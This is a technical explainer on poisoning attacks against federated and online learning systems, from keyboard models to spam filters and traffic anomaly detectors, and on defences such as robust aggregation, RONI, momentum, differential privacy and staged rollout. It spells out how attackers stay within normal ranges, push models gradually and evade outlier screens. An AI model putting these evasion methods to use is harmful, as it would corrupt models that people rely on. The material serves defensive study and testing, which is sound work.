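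The attacker's influence in this formula is proportional to $k/m$, and no rule can do fundamentally better. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) proves that someone who controls $k$ of $m$ data providers can always raise the average error on a chosen example by an amount proportional to $k/m$, provided the model already makes some mistakes on that example. The attack needs no wrong labels if the honest data has none.

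The formula leaves out indirect effects. Once attackers have shifted the model, honest devices start from the shifted version, so their updates change too. To see how much this could matter, suppose honest training multiplies any existing shift by $1 + g$ in each round. If the attackers add up to $b$ per round, the shift after $T$ rounds is at most

$$b\,\frac{(1+g)^T - 1}{g}$$

With $b = 0.01$ and 100 rounds, the direct contribution is 1. If honest training shrinks the shift by 1% a round, the total is 0.63. If honest training enlarges it by 1% a round, the total is 1.7, and at 5% a round, it is 26. Honest data usually shrinks the shift in a detector. A model that makes suggestions is more likely to have a positive $g$, because each accepted suggestion becomes honest training data that favors the shifted model.

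Clipping limits the length of the whole update but not how an attacker spreads it across parameters. In a keyboard model with 2.4 million parameters, an honest update of length $C$ that is spread evenly changes each parameter by $C/\sqrt{2{,}400{,}000}$, or about $C/1{,}550$. An attacker can put the full $C$ on one parameter, so a single fake phone can move it as far as about 1,550 honest phones together. Real updates aren't spread evenly, but the example shows why an operator may also want to limit the change to each parameter.

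Wang and colleagues' work on online classifiers also covered size limits and gives a similar example with two cases. In both, every input has a length of at most 1, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. With a single feature, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. With 10,000 features, only one of which is involved in each honest example, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

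A tight limit also slows honest training, as it did in the defence against MPAF. In tests with 10% of the stream poisoned, Wang and colleagues usually got the lowest error with limits that let 70% or 90% of honest examples through. The best limit for clipping may be different, because their filters discarded everything beyond the limit, while clipping only shrinks oversized contributions.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

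Suppose seven honest devices report changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 to one parameter, and a fake device reports 50. The plain mean is 7.1, although no honest device reported more than 1.2. Clipping each report at 2 lowers the mean to 1.1.

The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 1.03. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses versions of both rules that treat each parameter separately.

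*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which compares whole updates instead. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $m - k - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the assumed number of attackers. It then uses only the update with the lowest total. In the example, $m = 8$ and $k = 1$, so each report is compared with its five nearest neighbours. A report of 1.0 has the lowest total, 0.06, so the server uses it. A report of 1.2 has a total of 0.22, and the report of 50 has a total of about 12,000.

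Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together to get a false value chosen. If the server chose the update closest to all the others, one attacker could send 1,000 to move the average far from the honest values, and the second could send a value equal to the new average. With seven honest updates near 1, that value is about 126, and the server would choose it.

Now suppose only three devices have data on a rare feature. One honest device reports 1, and two fakes report 50.

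| Rule | Seven honest devices, one fake | One honest device, two fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| Mean clipped at 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Median | 1.0 | 50 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 1.03 | 50 |
| Krum | 1.0 | Not usable, since it needs at least seven devices to withstand two attackers |

The fakes control the median because they hold two thirds of the weight on this feature. Clipping does better here only because the operator knew that honest values were around 1. If other rare features have honest values around 40, a limit of 2 would cut those values to 2.

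Yin and colleagues worked out how accurate any rule can be when a fraction $\nu$ of the devices are attackers. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the error can't be lower than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\nu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the number of data points on each device. The $1/\sqrt{m}$ part is ordinary random error, which shrinks as more devices take part. The attacker's part stays the same unless honest devices lower $\nu$. With 10,000 devices, a 1% share does about as much harm as the random error.

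The trimmed mean comes close to this limit, and so does the median if each device has enough data, but only under fairly strong assumptions about honest updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that under weaker assumptions, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while more elaborate rules avoid this growth.

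### Honest devices that look like attackers

These rules assume that honest updates resemble each other. But people type in different languages and photograph different things, so an unusual update may be honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much these differences matter by training models to recognise handwritten digits. In one test, all 20 devices were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 devices were attackers.

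| Rule | Accuracy with no attackers, similar data on each device | Accuracy with no attackers, different data on each device | Accuracy with 20% attackers, different data on each device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping, which the same researchers developed, limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the fake report of 50 counts as 1.5, and the eight devices in the earlier example average 1.06.

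The five attackers in the last column used mimicry, in which they all sent exact copies of one honest device's update. A copy is identical to an honest update, so inspecting it alone cannot expose it, but the copies led the rules to give the copied device too much influence and the others too little. The plain mean did better against this attack than every defence in the table.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the median or Krum to the averages, which differ less from one another than single updates do. But one attacker can spoil a whole group. If 1,000 devices include ten attackers and the server uses groups of ten, the attackers can spoil up to ten of the 100 groups, so their share can rise from 1% of the updates to 10% of the averages. That may be acceptable when there are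 few attackers, since 10% is still far from a majority.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that random grouping, or bucketing, guarantees nothing in any particular round. Sometimes the groups will differ as much as the devices did, which is when an attacker can do the most damage. The paper proposes replacing each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, which gave a consistently smaller error than bucketing in its tests. The server has to compare individual updates to find those neighbours.

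Even an ideal rule for combining reports can't always recover the average of the honest devices. Suppose $k$ of $m$ devices are fake, and the server receives $k$ reports of 1 and $m - k$ reports of 0. The honest average is 0 if the fakes sent the 1s, but $k/(m-k)$ if they sent $k$ of the 0s. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it can't tell which average is right.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, turn this kind of argument into a measure of how far each rule can be from the honest average. Their unit is the typical spread of honest updates, meaning the root mean square distance from that average. The square of the worst-case error is at least $k/(m-2k)$ for every rule. With ten attackers among 1,000 devices, their formulas give:

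| Rule | Worst-case error, in units of honest spread |
|---|---|
| Any rule | At least 0.10 |
| Krum | Between 1.0 and 2.4 |
| MultiKrum, averaging the 990 best-scoring updates | Between 0.20 and 1.2 |

Krum does badly because it relies on a single update, which may be a full unit away from the average even if it is honest. MultiKrum averages many updates. Researchers had preferred it to Krum for years before Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that its error is bounded. The proof covers only one round, and the PoisonedFL attack defeated MultiKrum by pushing the model in the same direction over many rounds.

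### Small pushes that add up

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can do damage without sending extreme values. The attackers estimate the mean and spread of honest updates from the data on their own devices. They then all send the same update, which differs slightly from the mean in a harmful direction but stays within the normal range. Attackers controlling 20% of the devices reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. They could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

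Baruch and colleagues give an example with 24 attackers among 50 devices. To control the median, the attackers need two honest devices to report values more extreme than theirs. They calculate that a push of 1.75 standard deviations is small enough for this to happen, but they divide by all 50 devices, and counting only the 26 honest ones gives about 1.43.

Smaller groups have much less room. If honest values follow a bell curve, attackers with a share $\nu$ can move the median at most to the point with a fraction $1/(2(1-\nu))$ of honest values below it:

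| Attackers' share | Largest shift of the median in one round, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |

With 1,000 devices per round, the median varies at random by about 0.04 standard deviations, so the operator can't see a push of 0.013 in any one round. Over many rounds, the pushes add up faster than the random errors, which partly cancel. If honest training doesn't pull that parameter back, the pushes add up to 38 standard deviations over 3,000 rounds, compared with about 2 for the random errors.

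Krum is more exposed because a single attacker can supply the entire update. In a model with many parameters, each honest update contains a lot of random noise, and the squared distance between two honest updates averages twice the variance per parameter. If an attacker sends the mean plus $z$ standard deviations, the squared distance between that update and an honest one averages $1 + z^2$ times the variance per parameter. For any $z$ below 1, the attacker's update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, and Krum selects it. This assumes the attacker can estimate the mean well, which Baruch and colleagues did using a few corrupted devices.

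Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that every rule that looks at each round separately has this weakness, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For a small group of attacking devices, the theorem gives a lasting error proportional to the group's share, which is milder than the paper's description of training that can "eventually diverge". The error becomes large only if honest training corrects mistakes weakly. The theorem also requires a minimum number of attacking devices, about 37 for 3,000 rounds, so it doesn't cover an attacker with two or three.

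The solution they propose is momentum. Each device sends a running average of its updates:

$$v_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,v_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the device's new update, $v_t$ is the average it sends and $\beta$ is a number just below 1. With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, and the random variation of honest devices falls to about a tenth. A steady push doesn't shrink. If it was 0.3 standard deviations before, it is now about 3 and much easier to detect. In tests with 25 devices, of which five or 11 were attackers, momentum generally improved every rule they tried.

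The method depends on the same attackers staying in place. If different devices can be dishonest in each round, the proof of failure applies to every method, including momentum. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which makes their defence depend on identity checks. The defence also suits a fixed group of hospitals better than phones, because a phone that takes part in three of 3,000 rounds has almost no history to average. An attacker who keeps replacing fake accounts never builds up a history either.

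### Rules that discard minority data

A median isn't affected by the size of any value except the middle one, so the model never learns from rare values, even honest ones. In work on momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no attackers, on data in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With the median or the geometric median, accuracy stopped at 75% because the model had learned only the two most common digits. The trimmed mean and centred clipping didn't have this problem.

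A phone keyboard would face the same dilemma with nearly every word that the launch detector faces with rare pairs. If fewer than half the phones in a round have used a word, the median change for that word is zero, and the keyboard never learns it. If the server counts only the phones that used the word, two fake phones can set the median when only one honest phone has used it.

More honest data on the rare part would help, as would trusted examples of correct behaviour. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted examples to defend systems where most devices are attackers. The server gives every device the same small set of clean examples to include in its training. It then checks how confidently each returned model classifies those examples and discards models that differ too much from a reference. Jiang and colleagues report that this beat other defences on three image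 datasets, even when 90% of devices were attackers and used seven kinds of attack at once.

The same researchers designed both the defence and the test, and a 90% share is a very different problem from a few fakes among thousands of honest devices. The check also depends on what is in the clean set. An update that changes the model's response to one rare word, but not its responses to the server's examples, would probably pass.

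### Updates the server can't see

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so it conflicts with every defence that compares or clips them. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. If two phones have updates of 1.0 and 1.1 and their secret number is 300, one adds it and sends 301.0, and the other subtracts it and sends −298.9. The server learns nothing useful from either message alone, but the sum is still 2.1. For the eight devices in the earlier example, the server would learn only the total of 57. It could calculate the mean of 7.1 but couldn't find the median, run Krum or notice the 50.

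Karimireddy and colleagues call centred clipping compatible with secure aggregation because it needs only a sum of clipped differences. Each phone can clip its own difference before hiding the result. But a fake phone can skip the clipping, so compatibility alone doesn't protect against attackers.

Remote attestation could show that the phone runs the genuine app, which clips properly. A stricter approach is to make each phone prove that its hidden update is small enough. Such designs use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without giving it any other information. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list one of them, RoFL, in their survey. The general method has four steps:

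1. The phone clips its update and hides it for secure aggregation.
2. It also sends a commitment, a sealed version of the update that the server can't read and the phone can't later change.
3. It attaches a proof that the sealed update is no longer than $C$.
4. The server discards any phone whose proof fails, then checks that the total matches the remaining commitments.

The phone has to do more work and send more data, especially for models with millions of parameters. But the limit of $\eta TkC/m$ applies again, even though the server sees no individual update. The proof covers only the update's size, so a fake phone can still choose any direction within the limit, including sending small updates in the same direction every round.

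An operator can also run secure aggregation separately in small groups and take the median of the group averages, as in bucketing. With 6,500 phones in 100 groups of 65, ten attackers can spoil at most ten groups. But 51 attackers, less than 1% of the phones, could spoil more than half the groups if each landed in a different one. With smaller groups, attackers need more phones to spoil more than half, but each person's update is less well hidden.

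### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a released model can depend on any one contributor. The server clips each contributor's updates and adds random noise to the total, so the model would probably have turned out much the same without that contributor. Although designed to protect privacy, the technique also limits how much a malicious contributor can change the model.

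A number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and lower is stricter. In the basic version, adding one contributor can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Adding $k$ attackers one at a time applies that factor $k$ times:

$$\Pr[\text{bad outcome with } k \text{ attackers}] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \times \Pr[\text{bad outcome without them}]$$

The bad outcome can be anything, including a model that recommends one particular product. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening without an attack:

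| Attackers | Highest possible chance with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Highest possible chance with $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.2% | No useful limit |

The guarantee is strong against an attacker with one account but weakens exponentially as the number of accounts, $k$, grows. It also provides little protection against outcomes that were already likely. Many systems use a looser version of differential privacy that allows a small extra probability of failure, which also grows with $k$.

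These are upper limits for a worst-case attack, and real attacks may achieve much less. The limits don't depend on the attacker's method or on how rare the target is, so this is one of the few defences that cover targeted poisoning of a part of the model trained on little honest data.

In online learning, $\varepsilon$ has to cover everything a contributor sends during the period, not just a single record or round. Each new model trained on the same people's data weakens the guarantee. Twelve monthly releases with $\varepsilon = 1$ each could add up to $\varepsilon = 12$ for somebody who contributes to all of them, although more careful accounting may give a lower total. The limit on influence also holds only if the server enforces clipping. Under secure aggregation, a fake phone that ignores the clipping limit doesn't weaken honest users' privacy, but its own influence is no longer limited.

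The noise limits the influence of ten honest people with something unusual in common as much as that of an attacker's ten accounts. If the model can hardly learn a false association from ten fake accounts, it will also hardly learn a real word from ten speakers of a rare dialect.

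## Screening updates, releasing them in stages and testing the defences

Caps limit what one contribution can do, but a server can also try to recognise poisoned contributions and keep them out of training. It can compare a contribution with those from other contributors or with earlier ones from the same contributor, or it can train the model with and without the contribution and see what changes.

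### Comparing contributors with each other

F-Secure's outlier detector compares each computer's table with typical honest tables. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) describes DnC, a similar defence for model updates. In each round, the server finds the direction in which the updates differ most, measures how far each update lies along it and discards a fixed fraction of the updates, those with the largest values.

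This works if the attackers cause the largest difference, and a few attackers usually don't. Suppose a share $\nu$ of the devices all send the same false update, at a distance $d$ from the honest average and in a direction where honest updates hardly vary. If $s$ is the standard deviation of honest updates in the direction where they vary most, the attackers cause the largest difference only if

$$d > \frac{s}{\sqrt{\nu}}$$

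If 20% of the devices are fake, they stand out beyond 2.2 standard deviations. If only 1% are fake, they can go to 10 standard deviations before they stand out, and with 0.1% they can go to about 32. Below those distances, the largest difference is between groups of honest users, perhaps speakers of two different languages, and the server discards the users at the extremes of that difference. It discards the same fraction when nobody is attacking.

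### Comparing a contributor with its own past

Gabrielli and colleagues propose a filter called FLANDERS, in which the server predicts each device's next model from its recent rounds and measures how far the submitted model is from that prediction. If a device has no recent history, the server measures the distance from the current shared model instead. It then leaves out the models with the largest distances and combines the rest.

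The method assumes that honest training is more predictable than poisoning. To check this, the researchers followed one honest and one dishonest device for 50 rounds while the devices trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The honest device was more predictable under all four attacks the researchers tried. The difference was least clear for the attack by Baruch and colleagues, which keeps false updates within the normal range.

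Two devices are too few to establish a general rule, and some poisoned updates may be easier to predict than honest ones. The PoisonedFL attack, for example, pushes each parameter in the same direction throughout training.

Like momentum, this method needs contributors who take part repeatedly. If a server picks 1,000 of a million phones at random each round, only about 5% of them will have taken part in any of the previous 50 rounds. The server would have to compare the other 95% with the shared model, and a fake phone can pass that check by keeping its update small. The method suits email accounts with years of button presses much better.

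### A spam attack with correct labels

The comparisons above screen for unusual contributions, so they can flag harmless ones and miss damaging ones that look normal. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues instead tested contributions by their effect. They first built an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

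SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the word appears only in spam:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{S_w/S}{S_w/S + H_w/H}$$

- $S$ and $H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data.
- $S_w$ and $H_w$ are the numbers of those emails that contain the word $w$.

The filter also moves a word's score towards neutral if the score is based on very few emails. To classify a new email as spam, legitimate or unsure, it combines the scores of the email's most informative words.

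The attacker sends spam emails that contain a whole dictionary. The filter correctly learns them as spam, so the attacker doesn't need any false labels. But this training also makes every word in them look more like a sign of spam, including words that people use in ordinary mail.

Rare words change most. Take a training set with 5,000 emails of each kind, to which the attacker adds 101, or 1%. Leaving out the pull towards neutral, the scores are:

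| Word | Emails containing it before the attack | Attacker's share of emails containing it afterwards | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2 legitimate, 0 spam | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Common | 2,500 legitimate, 500 spam | 3% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In the experiments, poisoning 1% of the training emails made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. That test used a list of 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, which worked better than an English dictionary because it included slang and misspellings.

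A more precise version of the attack targets one future email. A company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) tested this with an attacker who knew half the words in the target email. With 101 attack emails added to 10,000 others, the filter misclassified the target more than 90% of the time.

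### Training with and without a contribution

The defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It works like this:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate test set from mail that the operator already has.
2. Train one filter on the training set and another on the same set plus the new email.
3. Count how many test emails each filter classifies correctly.
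4. Repeat with other random sets and average the difference.
5. Leave the new email out of the real training data if it made the results clearly worse.

The training sets have to be small because one email among 10,000 changes almost nothing. The researchers used 20 emails for training and 50 for testing. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those two numbers therefore separated all the dictionary emails from the ordinary spam.

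RONI did much worse against the attack on a single future email, because that email isn't in the test set. In Nelson's larger tests, it caught 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target email's words and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the latter case, RONI raised the share of target emails that reached the inbox from 0% to 21%.

An operator can improve on this by adding test cases for likely targets, such as bids and newsletters that a competitor might want to block, though this helps only with targets somebody has thought of. It also makes sense to test everything from one account, or from a group of linked accounts, as a single contribution, because an attacker could otherwise divide the damage among 100 emails and keep each one below the threshold.

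The method has drawbacks even without an attack. In the 2010 tests, it rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. The filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from about 97% to 95%, although its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. RONI also has to train several filters for every email it checks, which would be far too slow for a large neural network. Nelson warns that it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they differ from everything the filter has seen.

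### When the baseline moves

Every screening method compares new data with a baseline of what is normal. If the server recalculates that baseline from recent data, an attacker can shift it gradually, as with the running mean.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed this for a system designed to detect floods of hostile traffic on Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the ordinary variation in traffic, and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them.

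The attacker controls one site and plans to send a flood from it later. Beforehand, they send extra traffic of varying volume along the same route, so the detector learns that big swings on that route are normal. The detector missed 4% of floods on clean data, but 24% when the attacker increased traffic on the route by an average of 10% for one week.

The gradual version of the attack raises the amount every week. The detector discards whatever it flags and retrains on the rest, so each week's poison only has to get past a detector that the previous week's poison has already shifted. With growth of 5% a week, the attacker's chance of escaping detection reached 50% after three weeks. Reaching the same chance in a single week required an increase of about 18%. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to nearly 16%, so the gradual attack needed almost as large a total increase, but spread it over three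 smaller steps.

Nelson's thesis also tested attacks in which the added traffic grew by 15% a week. The detector rejected much of this traffic at first, but it learned from what it accepted, and within about a month its rejection rate had fallen to about 5%, as under the slower attacks. These multi-week tests used simulated traffic without long-term drift because, on the real data, the detector often worked badly from one week to the next even with no attacker.

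Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, replaced the detector with one less sensitive to extreme values. The new detector measures spread with medians instead of variance. After ten weeks of 2% growth, the attacker's chance of evading the new detector was still below 20%, compared with over 50% for the original. Faster growth worked for a few weeks and then became less effective, because the new detector rejected more of the extra traffic as the amount rose.

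An operator can also compare each new model with an older one that they trust. Under a limit of 5% change per week, a value can still grow to 2.65 times its original size in 20 weeks. Comparing the new model with the one from 20 weeks earlier would reveal that growth, but it would also reveal legitimate drift. The operator would then have to find out who supplied the change. If it came from thousands of unrelated contributors, it is probably legitimate.

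### Damage that appears later

Checking the model after every batch of data can miss a two-stage attack. In accumulative poisoning, which researchers introduced in 2021, the attacker first sends batches that hardly affect accuracy but make the model more sensitive to a particular later batch, and then sends that batch.

A single training step on a batch changes the model's error on honest data by roughly

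$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\; h \cdot g$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $h$ is the direction in which the error on honest data grows fastest, and $g$ is the same direction for the batch. Normally $h$ and $g$ roughly agree, so the product is positive and the error falls. The preparation moves the model to a place where the final batch makes $h \cdot g$ strongly negative. The error itself barely changes on the way there, and the error is what a check after each batch measures.

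In one test with small photographs, the poisoned final batch alone reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 78.5%. When the attacker had prepared the model beforehand, the final batch reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 71.5%, about twice as large a fall. The preparation had already lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which a comparison with an older model might have revealed. The attacker in these tests knew the model's complete state, including its random seeds, so somebody with a few accounts would probably do less damage.

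### What the flags are worth

Suppose 40,000 honest contributors submit something each day and five attackers do too. A filter flags 40 of the honest contributions, or 0.1%, and catches all five poisoned ones. That sounds excellent, but only five of the 45 flags are real. In general, the fraction of flags that are real is

$$\frac{cA}{cA + fH}$$

where $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of poisoned and honest contributions, $c$ is the fraction of poisoned ones that the filter catches and $f$ is the fraction of honest ones that it flags by mistake.

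| Honest contributions flagged | Poisoned contributions caught | Flags per day | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All 5 | 45 | 11% |
| 1% | All 5 | 405 | 1.2% |
| 3%, about the rate of RONI | All 5 | 1,205 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | A quarter, on average | 41 | 3% |

If a person needs ten minutes to look into a flag, 45 flags take 7.5 hours and 1,205 take about 200.

Waiting for repeated flags helps less than it seems, because false alarms aren't random. When F-Secure used its filter, the same unusual computers kept being flagged, and most of those it looked into were doing legitimate work. If false alarms were random and each honest contributor had a 0.1% chance of one per day, fewer than one of the 40,000 would get three flags in a month, so three flags would be strong evidence.

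Discarding flagged contributions is the cheapest response, but it excludes the same honest contributors again and again.

Another option is to give flagged contributions less weight. At a tenth of the normal weight, five attackers together count as half of one ordinary user. This doesn't help with a rare word if only the attackers have used it and the server averages over only those who did, because reducing all their weights by the same factor doesn't change the average.

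Human review works for contributions that people can read, such as launch counts, emails and ratings, but not for model updates. An attacker can also overwhelm the reviewers by sending, say, 500 strange but harmless contributions along with five poisoned ones.

When the operator can read the contributed data, the best compromise is probably to keep flagged contributions out of training, review those that affect something an attacker would gain from changing, and then return the honest ones to the training data.

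A limit on how much each identity can send is still necessary with any filter. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) reports that a filter made of several similar models caught up to 95.6% of attempts to poison a malware detector, while keeping most legitimate data. If 4.4% get through, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned samples in the training data can submit about 5,700.

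### Releasing a model in stages

Screening will miss some poison, so the operator should also test each new model before everyone uses it. A cautious procedure has these steps:

1. Store new contributions for a fixed period, such as a day, and drop those from accounts banned in the meantime.
2. Train a candidate model while people continue to use the current one.
3. Compare the candidate with the current model and with an older trusted one, using a fixed set of ordinary cases and a separate set for each likely attack.
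4. Release the candidate to a small random group of users and watch for errors and complaints.
5. Release it to everyone if the results stay within limits set in advance.
6. Keep the old model, the stored data and a log of which contributors' data went into which version.

This doesn't have to take weeks, since Cursor tests Composer before each release in a cycle of about five hours.

The attack-specific cases matter because targeted poisoning barely changes average accuracy. If a test set has 10,000 inputs and three of them concern the attacker's target, a completely successful attack lowers accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. Two training runs without poisoned data could easily differ by more. If the attack works on 10% of inputs about the target, a separate set of 29 such inputs gives the operator a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it works on 1%, the operator needs about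 300.

A small release doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose an app has a million users who each make 20 requests a day, and one request in a million concerns the target. If the update goes to 1% of users, they make 200,000 requests a day, so the target comes up about once in five days, and the user may not notice anything wrong.

The operator can't write test cases for every possible target, but they can run the old and new models on a large sample of real inputs, list the cases where the answers differ most and check how many contributors supplied the data behind each change. A big shift in how the spam filter treats knee cream emails deserves a closer look if 20 accounts supplied half of the button presses.

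The test cases must not come from the contributions under test. If the email provider checks its new filter against last month's button presses, the test set will include the spammer's "not spam" presses, and a poisoned filter will score higher for agreeing with them. The provider needs cases that its own staff have checked, and it has to replace those cases as ordinary mail changes.

### What waiting costs

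Holding data back makes the model slower to learn from honest contributors. If a spam campaign sends emails at a steady rate for 48 hours, a filter that trains on reports straight away might start to catch them after 12 hours and let a quarter through. With a 24-hour hold, it would start after 36 hours and let three quarters through. The same delay would hardly matter for a keyboard that learns a few new words a month.

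An email provider can reduce the harm from this delay by handling urgent cases outside the model. It can put the campaign's web addresses on a temporary block list while it holds back the training data. An attacker can get false entries onto that list too, but the provider can delete them immediately without retraining the model.

If operators shorten the wait when a drift detector reports that the data has changed, attackers can also target the detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study attacks on such detectors in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

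### Rolling back

When an operator finds poison in a released model, they should first restore an earlier version, then investigate, and then retrain without the suspected devices or accounts.

How hard it is to remove an attacker's data depends on the model. The launch detector's totals are sums, so the server can subtract a computer's table and get exactly the totals it would have had if that table had never been added. SpamBayes also works from counts and gives the same result whatever order the emails arrive in, so removing an attacker's emails removes their whole effect.

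Neural networks don't allow this, because later honest updates depend on the shifted model. The operator has to go back to a snapshot from before the first suspect contribution and repeat the training since then. In federated learning, the phones have to do this retraining. With secure aggregation, the log can show who took part in each round but not what they sent, which is enough to choose a snapshot.

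Some snapshots have to be old enough to predate an attack. If the operator keeps 30 daily copies and discovers an attack 45 days after it began, every copy may contain poison. Also keeping one copy a month for a year would add only 12 files.

Data that honest users contributed during the attack can also be poisoned, because they may have accepted the poisoned model's suggestions. If the model promoted a certain product, the operator should exclude everyone's data about that product from the time the model was in use.

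### A test protocol

An operator can't know how well these defences work without attacking them, preferably on a copy of the system. The test should go roughly as follows:

1. Set the pass mark before running anything.
2. Choose numbers of fake identities that an attacker could afford, for example 1, 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 accounts.
3. Let the simulated attacker know how the defence works and design the attack around it.
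4. Run the attack for as many updates as a real attacker would have, including a version that grows slowly over months.
5. Attack rare parts of the model as well as common ones, and record how many honest contributors supply data for each.
6. Measure how often the attack succeeds on its target, as well as overall accuracy and false alarms.
7. Measure the results for small honest groups, such as speakers of a minority language, with the defence on and off and no attacker present.

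The invented spam filter might pass if 20 accounts working for 30 days can get no more than 5% of knee cream spam into inboxes. The provider could also forbid the defence from lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point for any language group. Without that limit, the defence could pass by discarding everything unusual.

Testing a defence also takes many runs. If an attack fails in all 30 runs, its real success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 1%.

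Finding the smallest number of identities with which an attack succeeds is more useful than testing one number. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives estimates of the minimum number of poisoned samples that an attacker would need against three common types of anomaly detector. An operator can convert the minimum number of identities into the cost of an attack. If an attack starts to work at 60 accounts and each costs $3, the attacker must spend about $180, and anyone who would gain more than that has a reason to try.

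### Faults in published tests

Few published tests meet all of these conditions. Shejwalkar and colleagues criticised tests that assume unrealistic numbers of attackers, and Chen and colleagues criticised those that measure success only in the final round. The studies in this section also have other weaknesses.

The first test of RONI had no false alarms, but it used only 120 non-attack emails, all of them spam. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.5%. The larger test two years later, with somewhat different settings, found a rate of about 3%.

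The results for Antidote are probably too good for another reason. The one-week attack that worked best against the original detector worked worst against Antidote, and Nelson explains that it was designed to defeat PCA. The tests included no attack designed as carefully to defeat Antidote. The one-week tests also used the two weeks of real traffic on which the original detector worked best, so neither detector was tested on a difficult week.

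Published figures for the attacker's share can be wrong. Nelson and colleagues describe an attack of 300 emails on a training set of 5,000 as 16% of the original number, but the correct figure is 6%.

FLANDERS is a filter designed to work even when more than half of the devices are hostile and the attacker can see every honest update. That is a hard test in one respect, but many attackers can be easier to notice than one. Good results against 600 hostile devices out of 1,000 therefore wouldn't show whether the filter can find three.
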